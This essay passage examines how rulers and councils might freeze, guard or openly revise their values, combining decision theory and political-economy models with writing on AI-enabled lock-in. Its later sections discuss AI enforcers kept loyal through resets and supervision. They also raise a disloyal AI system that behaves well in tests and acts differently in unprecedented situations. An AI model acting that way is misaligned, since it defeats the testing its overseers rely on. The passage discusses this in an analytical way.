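The Russian could guess what he would want in middle age, but some choices change people in ways they cannot foresee. In *Opting*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (1985) uses the title word for choices that a person knows are likely to transform her core beliefs and desires and that she knows she cannot reverse. Afterward, she often goes on judging the life she chose against the one she rejected. Ullmann-Margalit's tentative examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved.

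Normally a person chooses well if she picks what best satisfies her desires, given what she believes. Ullmann-Margalit calls these beliefs and desires her rationality base. Someone who "opts", in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, makes a choice that will give her a new rationality base. She cannot know beforehand what it will be like, so she must choose "from within the prison of [her] present rationality base". Everitt's realistic chess player avoids this problem because it can predict exactly how it would play with a different goal. A ruler considering ten years of open debate about her religion cannot predict exactly how she would act afterward.

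Ullmann-Margalit returned to the subject in *Big Decisions* (2006) with the story of a man who put off having children because all his friends had become boring when they had theirs. He finally had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. He had come to approve of preferences that he had not wanted to acquire. She asks who could say whether he chose right, and on whose behalf.

The same difficulty would arise if the ruler gave up the faith and was glad she had. Her gladness would be weak evidence that she had corrected a mistake, because people whose values have drifted can also be pleased with the result. Her younger self would have been horrified, but that would not be strong evidence of drift if she had not yet heard the arguments.

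The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) makes a related point with an invitation to become a vampire. The person invited can learn everything that a human can know about vampires and still not know what being one is like. In a passage quoted in Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul says that the decision to have a child can sometimes be rational. But a childless person cannot make that decision rationally by imagining what life with the child would be like and assigning values to what she imagines. The ruler could still use other evidence, such as how many theologians lost their faith after the same course of reading.

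People change even when they try not to. Rushton points out that someone who decides in her early twenties never to risk a transformative experience will still be a different person in middle age. A ruler who forbids every argument about the faith may still become more fearful, or more bored with the faith, and either could change what she wants.

Ullmann-Margalit suggests dividing a big choice into small, reversible steps. A scholar offered a post abroad might teach there for a term before accepting. The ruler could let the adviser question one minor doctrine for a month, then check whether her other beliefs had changed. But small steps have their own danger. Ullmann-Margalit uses the word "drifting" for a life in which someone makes one small decision after another and only later sees that together they determined its course. She cites a report that many lawbreakers drift into their careers.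 Drifting is not always value drift, because the person's earlier self might have welcomed the result, but a ruler who never compares her views with the ones she started from could not tell whether her values had drifted.

She also speculates that people find such choices so hard to face that they sometimes convince themselves one option is inevitable. A ruler could come to believe that her faith forbids the debate and that she has nothing to decide. She would then freeze her values without ever asking whether she wanted to preserve them.

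Ullmann-Margalit limits her account to personal choices, excluding decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. A ruler's choice of reflection procedure is both personal and official. If open reflection goes badly, the ruler's subjects will have to live under the new values too, which may make the ruler more cautious than a person deciding whether to have a child.

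### Why ideal reflection does not choose the procedure

The ruler might try to avoid the problem by aiming at her idealized values and adopting whatever procedure leads to them. This would be easy for a machine whose goal is stored in one known place in its code, since its designers could improve its knowledge without changing the goal. But a person's values are mixed up with her beliefs, habits and moods. Anything that greatly improves her thinking may also change what she wants, and then someone has to decide which changes count as improvements.

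More information may not settle this. Suppose the ruler reads the lives of the faith's martyrs and then the letters of people whom her courts punished for leaving it. She pities the prisoners but accepts their suffering as necessary to preserve something precious. If she had read the letters first, the martyrs' lives might have struck her as propaganda, and she would have repealed the rule instead of keeping it, even though she ended up with the same information.

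She could pick the method of reflection she trusts most today, but she may be as torn about methods as she is about the rule. Relying on her current preference among methods would also leave her no way to correct it. If she trusts solitary prayer and learns that it would lead her to disown her daughter, she might reasonably conclude that something is wrong with the method.

Asking which method of reflection a ruler's ideal self would approve is circular, because she needs a method to find out who her ideal self is. Her approval afterwards is also a poor test, because thorough indoctrination would leave her grateful for it. She could have a second group check the first group's reasoning and a third group check the second's, but each new check could contain a mistake, and she would have to decide where to stop.

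Some conclusions may hold despite all these differences. Hardly any method she would recognise as careful thinking would lead her to want a famine, and perhaps most would also agree about the faith. The choice among methods matters little if they agree, but if they don't, no fact about her ideal self can settle the choice, and she will have to use the values she has now. A ruler with few settled convictions risks little by trusting a method she does not fully understand, but one with firm convictions could lose something she already cares about, so she has more reason to choose a method that leaves those convictions alone.

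### Whether a ruler who is sure has anything to fear

Firm conviction might seem to have the opposite effect. If the ruler is sure that the faith is true, she should expect honest inquiry to confirm it, and so she would have no reason to fear open reflection.

A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 supports this. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, the decision-maker can still do what she would have done without it, and she will do something else only if that now looks better. In symbols, where *a* is an action, *e* the evidence and *u* the utility:

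E[maxₐ E(u | a, e)] ≥ maxₐ E(u | a)

The left side is the value she expects if she sees the evidence before acting, and the right side is the value she expects if she acts without seeing it.

Suppose that the rule against leaving the faith rests on one passage of scripture, and the ruler is 80% confident that the passage is genuine. The right choice, which is to keep the rule if the passage is genuine and repeal it if the passage is a forgery, is worth 10 to her. The wrong choice is worth 0. Without more evidence she keeps the rule, with an expected value of 8. Now a scholar offers a free test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the passage is genuine. If she follows the result, her expected value rises to 9.

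There is an 8% chance that the passage is genuine and the test wrongly identifies it as a forgery, leading her to repeal a rule she should have kept. But there is an 18% chance that the passage is a forgery and the test detects this. A test that was right only six times out of ten would neither help nor harm her, because even after a result of "forgery" she would still think the passage was probably genuine and would not change her decision.

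The theorem applies only if the person who acts on the evidence wants the same things as the person who decided to look at it. Suppose the ruler expects her months with the scholar to end her reverence for scripture, so that she will repeal the rule whatever the test shows. By her present values, repeal is right only if the passage is a forgery, so she now expects 2 if she takes the test and 8 if she refuses it. The evidence is still free and accurate, but she expects to be 6 worse off if she looks at it.

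The theorem also requires her to expect that she will weigh the evidence correctly. If she thinks a clever adviser could talk her into anything, she has a reason to avoid the conversation even though her values would not change.

The philosopher Saul Kripke's dogmatism paradox seems to give her a reason to avoid the evidence even if neither problem arises. If she knows that the faith is true, then any evidence against it must be misleading. She does not want to be misled, so she should resolve now to ignore all evidence against the faith. Something must be wrong with this reasoning, since anyone who knew anything could use it to ignore every objection to what they know.

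The philosopher Gilbert Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once the ruler hears a strong objection, she may no longer know that the faith is true, and then she cannot dismiss the objection on the ground that she knows it must be misleading. This explains why she should take the objection seriously after hearing it, but it does not obviously explain why she should not avoid hearing it while she still has the knowledge.

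Good's theorem implies that a ruler who is 95% confident in her beliefs does not expect to lose by examining more evidence, because her calculation already includes the chance that it will mislead her. If she is completely certain and reasons by the rules of probability, no ordinary evidence will change her mind, so she loses nothing by looking. Her fear of inquiry makes sense only if she doubts that she will reason well or expects it to change what she wants. Many believers have both worries about themselves without doubting their faith.

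A ruler who is sure she is right therefore has nothing to fear from reflection only if she also trusts her own future mind. Even then she has no reason to reflect, because she expects the inquiry to leave her decisions unchanged and, as Bostrom points out, information that will never affect a decision has no value. A slight drawback, such as a rumour of doubts in the palace, would be enough for her to decline.

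He also notes that someone with reliable expert advice may not need to know much herself. The ruler could have the adviser study the scripture and report only whether the passage is genuine. She would get the benefit of the evidence without spending months on arguments that might change her.

### Choosing among three procedures

In an invented example, the ruler scores every outcome by what she values today. Freezing her values scores 100. Open reflection scores 130 if it corrects an error in her values, because she accepts that the error was keeping her from something she values, and 40 if it leads to drift. If reflection would leave her values unchanged, every procedure scores 100 and her choice makes no difference, so she can assume that it will change them. The probability that the change is a correction is *p*.

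Under guarded reflection, the guard lets through 70% of corrections and 10% of drifts. A blocked change leaves her with 100. The expected values are:

- Frozen values: 100
- Guarded reflection: p(0.7 × 130 + 0.3 × 100) + (1 − p)(0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 100) = 94 + 27p
- Open reflection: 130p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 90p

| Probability that a change is a correction | Frozen | Guarded | Open | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
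| 0.1 | 100 | 96.7 | 49 | Frozen |
| 0.5 | 100 | 107.5 | 85 | Guarded |
| 0.9 | 100 | 118.3 | 121 | Open |

Freezing is best for the ruler if p is below about 0.22, guarded reflection is best from there to about 0.86, and open reflection is best above that. Without a guard, she would freeze her values whenever p was below two-thirds. The option of a guard therefore leads some rulers to choose guarded reflection instead of freezing, and others to choose it instead of open reflection. If the guard's test favours her current commitments, as approval by a record of her present self probably would, she chooses a value-preserving procedure unless she is at least about 86% confident that a change would be a correction.

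A ruler who is sure of the faith thinks any change of mind about it would be a mistake, so she will put p close to zero and prefer to freeze. But her preference may be very weak. If she thinks there is only a 1% chance that reflection would change her mind, open reflection leaves her an average of 0.6 points worse off than freezing. A foreign ally who asked her to hold an open debate could persuade her by offering something worth one point.

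The wide range in which the guard is best depends on how well it distinguishes corrections from drifts. Suppose that it still lets through 70% of corrections, but the share of drifts that it lets through rises while everything else stays the same:

| Share of drifts the guard lets through | Freezing is best | Guarded reflection is best | Open reflection is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | p below 0.22 | 0.22 to 0.86 | p above 0.86 |
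| 40% | p below 0.53 | 0.53 to 0.80 | p above 0.80 |
| 70% | p below 0.67 | Never | p above 0.67 |

In the last row, the guard lets through corrections and drifts equally often. It does no better than blocking three changes in ten at random, so the ruler should either freeze her values or reflect openly. If the Russian's wife kept her promise, she would block every change, and he would do exactly as well as if he had frozen his decision. To do better, he would have needed to let her hear the reasons he had at forty-five and judge whether they would have persuaded him at twenty-five.

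## Models of how ruling groups choose rules for later change

The Russian nobleman had to find someone who could refuse him. Members of a ruling group can already refuse one another if none of them can act alone, but each also has to worry that the others will change their minds. Suppose a council of seven governs the state with the compulsory faith. The treasurer thinks there is a 1% chance that long talks with the AI adviser would end her own devotion, and a 10% chance for each of her colleagues. If their chances are independent, her estimates imply a 47% chance that at least one of the other six will change. If all seven reason like this, they may vote unanimously to forbid the talks, although each would happily talk to the adviser if no one else did.

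A group can therefore freeze its values even if no member wants protection from her own future self. The models below, most of them by economists, show several ways this can happen and some ways it can fail.

### Doctrine as a treaty

A fixed doctrine can serve as a treaty between factions that do not trust each other. Suppose a doctrine gives religious courts authority only over marriage. On a seven-member council, three members want the courts to have more power, three want them to have less, and one is undecided. Each faction scores the current rule at 60, victory at 100 and defeat at 0. If the council reopened the rule, each faction would have an even chance of winning and so an expected score of 50. Both factions therefore prefer to keep the current rule, even though neither likes it.

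Giving each faction another guarantee, such as a secure veto over the courts' powers, could distinguish this motive from devotion to the clause. Members who valued the clause only as a treaty between factions would then let the adviser question it, but members who believed in it would not.

A treaty lasts only while enough of its signatories would act against a breach. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) gives the example of the French Revolution, in which full democracy replaced the monarchy, Robespierre's Committee of Public Safety then took greater powers, and Napoleon ended up as emperor. It argues that revolutions succeed mostly by realigning the existing power structure. On this view, outside critics are less of a threat to the council's creed than four members who discover that they would all gain by dropping it.

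### Refusing a reform that everyone likes

*Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models groups whose current decisions determine who will hold power later. In one example, an elite rules an absolute monarchy but would prefer a constitutional one. A constitutional monarchy would give power to the middle class, which would then introduce democracy, the system the elite likes least. If the elite cares enough about the future, it keeps the absolute monarchy.

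The numbers below are invented, and a limited franchise takes the place of the constitutional monarchy.

| | Absolute monarchy | Limited franchise | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite's payoff each year | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Middle class's payoff each year | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Who decides on the next change | Elite | Middle class | All voters |

Suppose the elite values each year's payoff at 90% of the same payoff a year earlier. Keeping the monarchy forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. A limited franchise that lasted forever would be worth 70. But the middle class would extend the vote after a year, so the elite would get 7 once and 2 every year after that, which is worth 7 + (0.9 × 2)/(1 − 0.9) = 25. The elite therefore refuses the reform, and the monarchy stays even though both classes prefer the limited franchise.

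The middle class could promise to stop at the limited franchise, but once in power it would gain by breaking the promise. A barrier it could not remove would solve this problem, which is one use for the unamendable clauses in some real constitutions. Even a temporary barrier would help, since the reform would be worth slightly more than 50 to the elite if the franchise stayed limited for nine years. The elite would also accept the reform if it thought the chance of the second step, to democracy, was below 44%. A very impatient elite, which valued next year's payoff at less than 40% of this year's, would reform without any barrier.

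The same payoffs could apply to a council deciding whether to let scholars question its doctrine. Its seven members would like scholars to examine everything except the rule against leaving the faith, because the scholars could remove forged passages that embarrass the clergy. Suppose the scholars would do the work only if they got enough new seats to form a majority, and would then open that rule to question too. The council would keep the whole doctrine closed, including the forged passages, even though no member expects ever to change her mind about anything.

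In this model, everyone's preferences stay the same and only the people making decisions change. The council could therefore avoid the problem by listening to the scholars without giving them seats. An AI adviser would make this easy, since it needs no seat in return for its help. But the problem returns if the adviser's arguments convert four members, because those four can then do what the scholars would have done.

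A later model, in *Social Mobility and Stability of Democracy* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2018), allows for changes of this kind within one person. People move between social classes, so a person's political preferences depend on what her "future selves" will want, and those selves may disagree. Institutions develop through an implicit interaction between the people who occupy the same social position at different times. Similarly, a council member who might join another faction in ten years has to consider which rules she would want that faction to have, both while she opposes it and after she joins it.

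In the model, a group might also have reasons to restrict movement between positions. The middle class loses from mobility at the bottom, and the rich and the poor may join in opposing mobility at the top. Council members could have similar reasons to care which colleagues the adviser talks to.

### Binding successors who want something else

A government that expects to lose office can still limit what its successors do. Alesina and Tabellini (1987) showed how public debt could do this in the working paper *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy*, a version of which appeared in a journal in 1990. In the working paper, they assume that two parties want different public goods and alternate in office at random. Neither can dictate its successor's taxes or spending, but every government honours the debts it inherits.

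A stripped-down version of their model, without taxes or interest, shows the incentive. Suppose a party wants only an army, its rival wants only welfare, and revenue is 100 in each of two terms. The party can borrow *b*, spend 100 + *b* on the army now and leave the next government 100 − *b*. If it loses, the repayment comes out of welfare, which it does not care about. If its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of army spending and *P* is its chance of re-election, it does best to borrow

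b = 100(1 − P)/(1 + P)

A party certain of re-election borrows nothing, one with an even chance borrows 33, and one with a one-in-four chance borrows 60. In the full model too, debt rises as re-election becomes less likely, and also as the parties' preferences move further apart.

Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, assume instead that governments disagree about how much to spend in total. A conservative government knows that a successor who wants more public spending will replace it. Spending then ends up between the levels that the two governments would choose if each ruled in both periods, so the conservatives only partly control their successor. Only a conservative government more stubborn than its successor borrows more than it would if it were staying in power. Pettersson Lidbom (2000), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use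 of Debt*, explains that stubbornness here means giving more weight to one's preferred level of spending than to the cost of spreading taxes badly over time. A left-wing government has the opposite incentive. It raises taxes and pays off debt so that its thrifty successor will have money to spend.

The two models make different predictions about left-wing governments, and Pettersson Lidbom tested them with data from 277 Swedish municipalities across seven elections between 1976 and 1994. He estimated that right-wing governments certain of defeat increased debt by 15% compared with those certain of re-election, and that left-wing governments certain of defeat reduced it by 11%. This fits Persson and Svensson's model better. The result is also some evidence that politicians care about policy after they leave office, although a party that hoped to return would care too.

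There is reason for some caution about this result. Pettersson Lidbom could not observe what governments expected, so he inferred it partly from how often power had changed hands in each municipality. This method would mislead if politically unstable municipalities borrowed differently for some other reason, though his test found no sign of fixed differences between municipalities. Also, four earlier studies, using data from America or groups of rich countries, had found no systematic evidence of strategic borrowing.

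A council could bind its successors to the faith in a similar way by hiring ten thousand preachers on thirty-year contracts. The contracts would constrain later councils only if they honoured them, just as debt constrains later governments only if they repay it. The preachers would also cost the present council money, so it would have little reason to hire them if it expected the next council to be equally devout.

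A council that nobody can remove may still have to worry about successors, because its own members can change their values. If four of its seven members do, the new majority is like a rival party that has replaced the old one. Here, *P* is the chance that the majority keeps its present values.

### Trying open debate for a while

The council could allow open debate and vote regularly on whether to continue it, rather than settling the matter for good. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici 2009) models how long a group continues such an experiment. In the model, a safe policy gives everyone the same steady payoff. A reform gives nothing to members it does not suit and gives the others lump sums at random times. A member who receives a lump sum knows that the reform suits her, while those still waiting become steadily more pessimistic that it suits them.

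Suppose the safe policy pays 1 a year and the reform pays winners an average of 2. Someone who looked no further than the present would want the reform only while she thought she had at least a 50% chance of being a winner. A single ruler would keep going for longer, because trying the reform is the only way to learn whether it suits her. Strulovici shows that she stops when her probability of being a winner falls to

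p = μs / (μg + g − s)

Here *s* is the safe payoff, *g* is the average payoff to a winner, and μ is the yearly discount rate divided by the number of payments a winner can expect each year. If the discount rate is 10% and winners are paid once every five years on average, μ is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and she stops at 25%. Starting from 60%, she would wait about seven and a half years for a first payment before giving up. An extremely large group with the same starting point gives up after two years, because each voter has so little control over later decisions that she votes as if there were nothing to gain from learning.

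Strulovici names two risks that make groups more reluctant than a single ruler to try a reform. In the "loser trap", members who benefit from the reform gain enough votes to make it permanent, and everyone else has to live under it. In "winner frustration", members who have not benefited vote the reform down, and the winners lose its benefits. On a seven-member council that tried open debate, four members who benefited could continue it over the objections of the other three, but if only two benefited, the other five could end it.

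These risks can make the value of an experiment negative, even when the reform looks better than the status quo. In an invented example, three members consider a one-year trial of open debate, followed by a majority vote on whether to keep it for ten more years. The trial has two equally likely outcomes, and each member is equally likely to occupy any position.

| How the debate turns out | Yearly payoffs to the three members | Average | Majority vote |
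|---|---|---|---|
| Two members gain a little | +1, +1, −5 | −1 | Keep |
| One member gains a lot | +11, −1, −1 | +3 | Drop |

The debate is worth an average of 1 a year to each member, so committing to all eleven years would be worth 11 to each. But after a one-year trial, the majority would keep the debate only when it does more harm than good. Each member expects to gain 1 in the trial year and lose a total of 5 over the next ten. Because this is a net loss of 4, all three reject the trial. I. J. Good's theorem that free evidence cannot hurt a decision-maker does not apply here, because other people will also act on what the trial reveals.

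Members who trusted one another could avoid this outcome. The member who gained 11 could pay each of the others 2 a year to continue, and all three would be better off. The council could also require unanimity to continue the debate. Someone would then end it after the trial year, but the trial would still be worth 1. Strulovici shows that experimenting never has negative value under unanimity, although winners then have less chance of keeping a good reform.

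His own remedy is a voting threshold that rises on a schedule fixed at the outset. The council might require three votes to continue the debate in the first year, four in the third and five in the sixth. If open debate is worth having, more members should discover this over time. In his basic model, a suitable schedule produces the amount of experimentation that is best for the group as a whole.

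People may also be less cautious than the theory predicts. *Collective experimentation* (Freer, Martinelli and Wang, 2020) tested a simplified version of the model in the laboratory. Under the model, simple majority rule should have led groups to abandon experiments too early, but it produced better results than the theoretically optimal rule, which allowed no votes at intermediate stages. The stakes in a laboratory game are much lower than in a decision about a state religion, but the finding is a reason not to assume that real councils would give up open debate as quickly as the model implies.

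In Strulovici's model, members learn which policy serves them, but their values don't change. A ruling group could therefore reject open reflection without fearing value drift, and an outsider who saw the vote might wrongly conclude that the group was trying to protect its values.

### Seven members and their advisers

The risk that a group's values will change depends heavily on whether its members change together. Suppose each of the group's seven members has a 10% chance of changing her values over the next decade. If these changes are independent, the chance that at least one member changes is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, but the chance that a majority of four or more changes is only about 0.3%. If the 10% chance instead comes entirely from a shared adviser who would change all seven members' values at once, the chance that a majority changes is 10%.

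| Members who must change before the council drops a rule | Independent changes | One adviser moves everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 52% | 10% |
| Four of seven | 0.3% | 10% |
| All seven | 1 in 10 million | 10% |

If the members share an adviser, the council is as exposed as a single ruler under any voting rule. If the members change independently, majority rule gives strong protection. Unanimity adds more, but only if the doctrine stays in force until the council repeals it. If the doctrine lapses unless all seven members renew it, one changed member is enough to end it, and the risk is 52%.

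These risks also affect how much the council will bind its successors. In the borrowing example, a council with a 10% chance of losing its majority to a change of values would borrow about 5 for every 100 of revenue, but it would borrow almost nothing if the chance were 0.3%.

Giving each member her own adviser would reduce the risk only if the advisers fail separately. Seven copies of the same AI model might mislead everyone in the same way. If each member has a 10% chance of changing, and 2 of those percentage points come from a cause that would change all seven together, the chance that a majority changes is about 2.1%, compared with 0.3% if members change independently.

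Separate advisers also help the council tell correction from drift. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a sound argument against the rule exists. Each member has an 80% chance of being convinced if it exists, and a 10% chance of being misled if it doesn't. With independent advisers, a majority would accept a sound argument 97% of the time and be misled 0.3% of the time. If a majority changed their minds, the chance that they had heard a sound argument would be about 95%. With one shared adviser who moves everyone or no one, that chance would be about 30%.

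Unanimity would protect the doctrine slightly better but would block most corrections, since all seven members would accept a sound argument only 21% of the time. Members who want to keep the doctrine even if it is mistaken should therefore prefer unanimity. Those who mainly fear manipulation do better with majority rule and separate advisers, a much more accurate safeguard than the one in the single ruler's calculation. A member who controls the shared adviser's instructions may oppose both, because she would lose a way to influence the other six.

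### When disagreement favours open debate

Disagreement can also make a group more open than any of its members would be alone. Suppose three equally strong factions each want to freeze their own reading of scripture. Each scores its own reading at 100, a rival's at 0 and continuing open debate at 40. If they fought over which reading to freeze, each would have a one-in-three chance of winning, for an expected score of about 33. So all three prefer open debate, though each would freeze its own reading if it ruled alone.

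Two factions might try to exclude the third by freezing a compromise worth 50 to each. But the third could offer one of them a better deal, and the partner left out could then make a better offer of its own. A faction that cannot tell whether it will be in the final alliance has reason to accept the 40.

Confidence makes open debate still more attractive to the three factions. If each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning the argument, and scores an open debate by how it expects the debate to end, each gives it a score of 60. The three chances add up to 180%, so the factions can't all be right, but their overconfidence helps them agree to an open debate. A single ruler who is equally sure of her reading has no such reason to open the debate, because she can already enforce that reading.

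Strulovici also found that when one member learns that a reform benefits her, the others become more willing to continue it, because it is now more likely to survive long enough to benefit them too. This effect would help keep such a debate going. A losing faction might still try to end the debate, so the agreement would last longer if no faction could end the debate alone.

By the same reasoning, the factions have no motive to allow debate on questions where they agree. If all three support a rule against leaving the faith, they can argue freely about scripture and still forbid the adviser to question that rule.

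## What AI would let rulers hold fixed

The elite in the earlier example kept its absolute monarchy because nothing could stop the middle class, once in power, from extending the vote. An AI system built to enforce the limited franchise might have prevented that. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems around a compromise, then give those systems the military means to enforce it. A council could use such a system, belonging to neither side, to enforce a treaty between its factions.

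Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also argue that an institution could use AI to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They mostly leave open whether anyone would build such an institution.

### Storing the values

The institution first needs a record of its values that is detailed enough to settle cases nobody has thought of. Written texts are poor records of this kind. The Bible, for example, contains too little information for anyone to work out what its writers would have thought about later technologies. Similarly, the ruler's decree that nobody may leave the faith doesn't cover a believer's digital copy. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an emulation of the ruler's brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI system that has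 spent years asking her about unusual cases.

The record also has to survive. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of going wrong between checks. If the institution goes by the majority, the chance of getting the wrong digit is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. These figures assume the copies fail independently. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep others far away, and then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

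A good record of a ruler's values is useful under all three procedures. If she freezes her values, she can treat the record as binding. If she prefers guarded reflection, she can reject any change that conflicts with it. Under open reflection, she can consult it to see how much her values have changed.

### Keeping the enforcers loyal

The ruler also needs AI systems that will act on the record. Nobody yet knows how to give advanced AI systems exactly the goals their designers intend, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem. It could ban competing systems, which would let it use slow and expensive ones, and its engineers could spend years studying how each one works. Small errors might also be acceptable, since a ruler might prefer an AI system that shares most of her values to a line of human heirs who become less devout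 with each generation.

However, a loyal system might not stay loyal. Human goals change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. An AI system could be free of the first three, but it has to keep learning about the world to govern it. If its goals are not separate from the rest of its thinking, learning may change them. Error correction does not prevent this, because the goals can change while the system correctly processes accurate information, without any damage to its data.

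The institution would therefore avoid relying on any system that had been learning for a long time. It could reset systems that do short tasks to a tested state after each task. A researcher that needed years of experience would work under a copy that had much less exposure to the subject, and each result would need that copy's approval. For the hardest questions, the institution would start up the original mind again and tell it only what it needed to know. Forethought's essay on persistence, by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution.

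The institution could start several copies and give them the evidence in different orders. A ruler would fail this check if her verdict depended on whether she read the martyrs' lives or the prisoners' letters first.

Resets and supervision are best suited to a ruler who wants to freeze her values. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that they can block all kinds of change, including changes that come from reflection and that many people would want. They could support guarded reflection if the restarted mind had authority to approve amendments. Under open reflection, the ruler could use them to detect sabotage and lies, but they would not constrain her conclusions.

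Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about storage and defence solid but are less sure about loyalty. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but they cannot rule out every possible source of drift.

### Death, rebellion and invasion

Governments' values have often changed after a leader died. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Both claims could be right, since most dictators may lose power for reasons other than ageing, while the regimes that outlive their leaders change with each new one. An AI judge that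 can be restarted would never need a successor, so it would avoid this source of change.

Rebels usually succeed because soldiers and officials help them or stand aside. If loyal AI systems replaced both, the remaining rebels would face a much stronger state. The state could also afford to have AI systems watch them. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expected the price to fall. They think far less surveillance might be enough, as long as the state stopped anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, a rival power or a settlement in space beyond its reach.

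Invasion is harder to rule out. The argument depends on one institution dominating the world. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did not, and it ended after twelve years when it lost a war. Foreigners can also change a regime without invading. Caplan thought this happened when Soviet party members saw how much richer and happier people were elsewhere.

Security of this kind protects whatever procedure the ruler has chosen, so it would protect an open debate from a coup. But it also removes pressures that used to change rulers who did not want to reflect, which makes it easier for rulers to keep their values fixed.

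### Longer lives, designed successors and edited desires

Most of MacAskill's additions concern the people in charge and their successors. In one example, Stalin uploads his mind in the 1950s, or trains an AI system to imitate him closely, and copies of him then fill the Politburo, the police and the army. If the copies did not change, this would nearly fix Stalin's values in place. A long life without copying would fix a ruler's values less reliably, since a ruler who lived for a thousand years would have more time to drift and to think. She might choose open reflection more readily, knowing that she did not have to settle the question before she died.

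MacAskill also expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually choose the preferences of biological children too. The ruler could then fill her country with people who sincerely never want to leave the faith, and would have little need to watch them. MacAskill cites Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die, and suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If so, designing successors would help keep values frozen by removing the people most likely to ask for a change. The ruler could instead make her successors curious and willing to argue with her, which would support open reflection.

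A person might also edit her own mind. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who makes himself certain of his belief whatever the evidence, which would freeze the belief completely. In guarded reflection, a ruler could use the same technology to try out a new conviction and later restore the old one. In open reflection, she might use it to remove her vanity before hearing the arguments. The first edit carries the most risk, because if it gave her a preference that protects itself, she would not want to undo it.

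None of this has to be ready at the start. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and uses those twenty to secure forty. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

Longer stages alone would not keep a government in power indefinitely. If each stage carries a 10% risk of losing power, the government has a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, which would take just over 10,000 years, and that chance falls towards zero as more stages pass. If the risk also halves at every stage, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power. A ruler could use the extra time for open reflection before deciding whether to fix anything. But each stage also gives her a chance to add another protected law, so she could end up with frozen values without planning to.

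### How guarded reflection would run

Suppose the adviser has persuaded the ruler that anyone over thirty should be free to leave the faith. At the start of her reign, she saved an AI model of herself and gave it a veto. The procedure might then run like this:

1. The ruler states the change she wants, with her reasons and the evidence that moved her.
2. One province tries the new rule for a year. If the technology exists, a digital copy of the ruler also lives with the new belief, while she postpones acting on it herself.
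3. Officials start several copies of the saved model. The copies hear the arguments in different orders, question the ruler and check whether the adviser deceived her.
4. If enough copies approve, the change becomes law and the officials save a new record beside the old one. Otherwise, the province returns to the old rule.

The return to the old rule has to happen automatically, because by then the ruler may prefer the new one. This changes the law back but does not undo changes in her mind. Officials can replace a digital ruler with last year's copy, though Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that resetting minds could be seriously wrong if those minds matter morally. A biological ruler who no longer believed in the old rule would still have to govern under it.

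The saved copies also need a way to recognise drift. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests looking for three signs: the new view plainly contradicts the original values, the earlier self would conclude from an honest summary of the new view that a rule it never wanted broken has been broken, or the verdict depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments.

Looking for contradictions would block the ruler's reform at once, since her founding commitment was that nobody may leave. In practice, this check prevents her from changing any value she stated clearly. Short summaries are also risky, because almost any change of heart sounds like betrayal to a listener who hasn't heard the reasons. Varying the order of the arguments tests how she reached her conclusion without ruling out any conclusion, so it suits a ruler who fears manipulation but wants to correct her mistakes.

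### Why short trials miss slow change

Suppose the officials score the ruler's devotion from 0 to 100 each month and reject any change of five points or more. She starts at 100. A clever argument might lower her score by twenty points in one month, while years of comfortable living might lower it by one point a month.

| | Compared with the previous month | Compared with the original record | Score after four years if nothing stops the change |
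|---|---|---|---|
| One clever argument | Rejected in the first month | Rejected in the first month | 80 |
| Years of comfortable living | Never rejected | Rejected in the fifth month | 52 |

Comparing her with the original record catches the slow decline, but it would also catch a slow correction, such as a growing sense over ten years that forced belief is worth little. The officials could therefore respond to a large total change with a longer review, and use the automatic veto only for sudden changes.

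A test also needs to be precise enough to detect the change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) checks this by comparing two sets of answers from the same unchanged AI model, so that any difference between them is noise. Kaplan also calculates how large a real change the test could miss. If the ruler's scores vary by three points from month to month by chance, comparing one month with the next won't reliably detect a one-point loss.

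Some changes show up only in situations that a trial cannot include. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that testers may be unable to simulate years of experience cheaply. A disloyal AI system that recognised such a situation could behave well in every test and act differently when the situation arose. They suggest supervising the system closely whenever something unprecedented happens, and giving supervisors tools to read its internal workings.

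An experiment with language models shows both sudden and gradual change. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape their replies. Each model began with an empty prompt, tested drafts in conversations, and either adopted a draft or signaled that it had finished.

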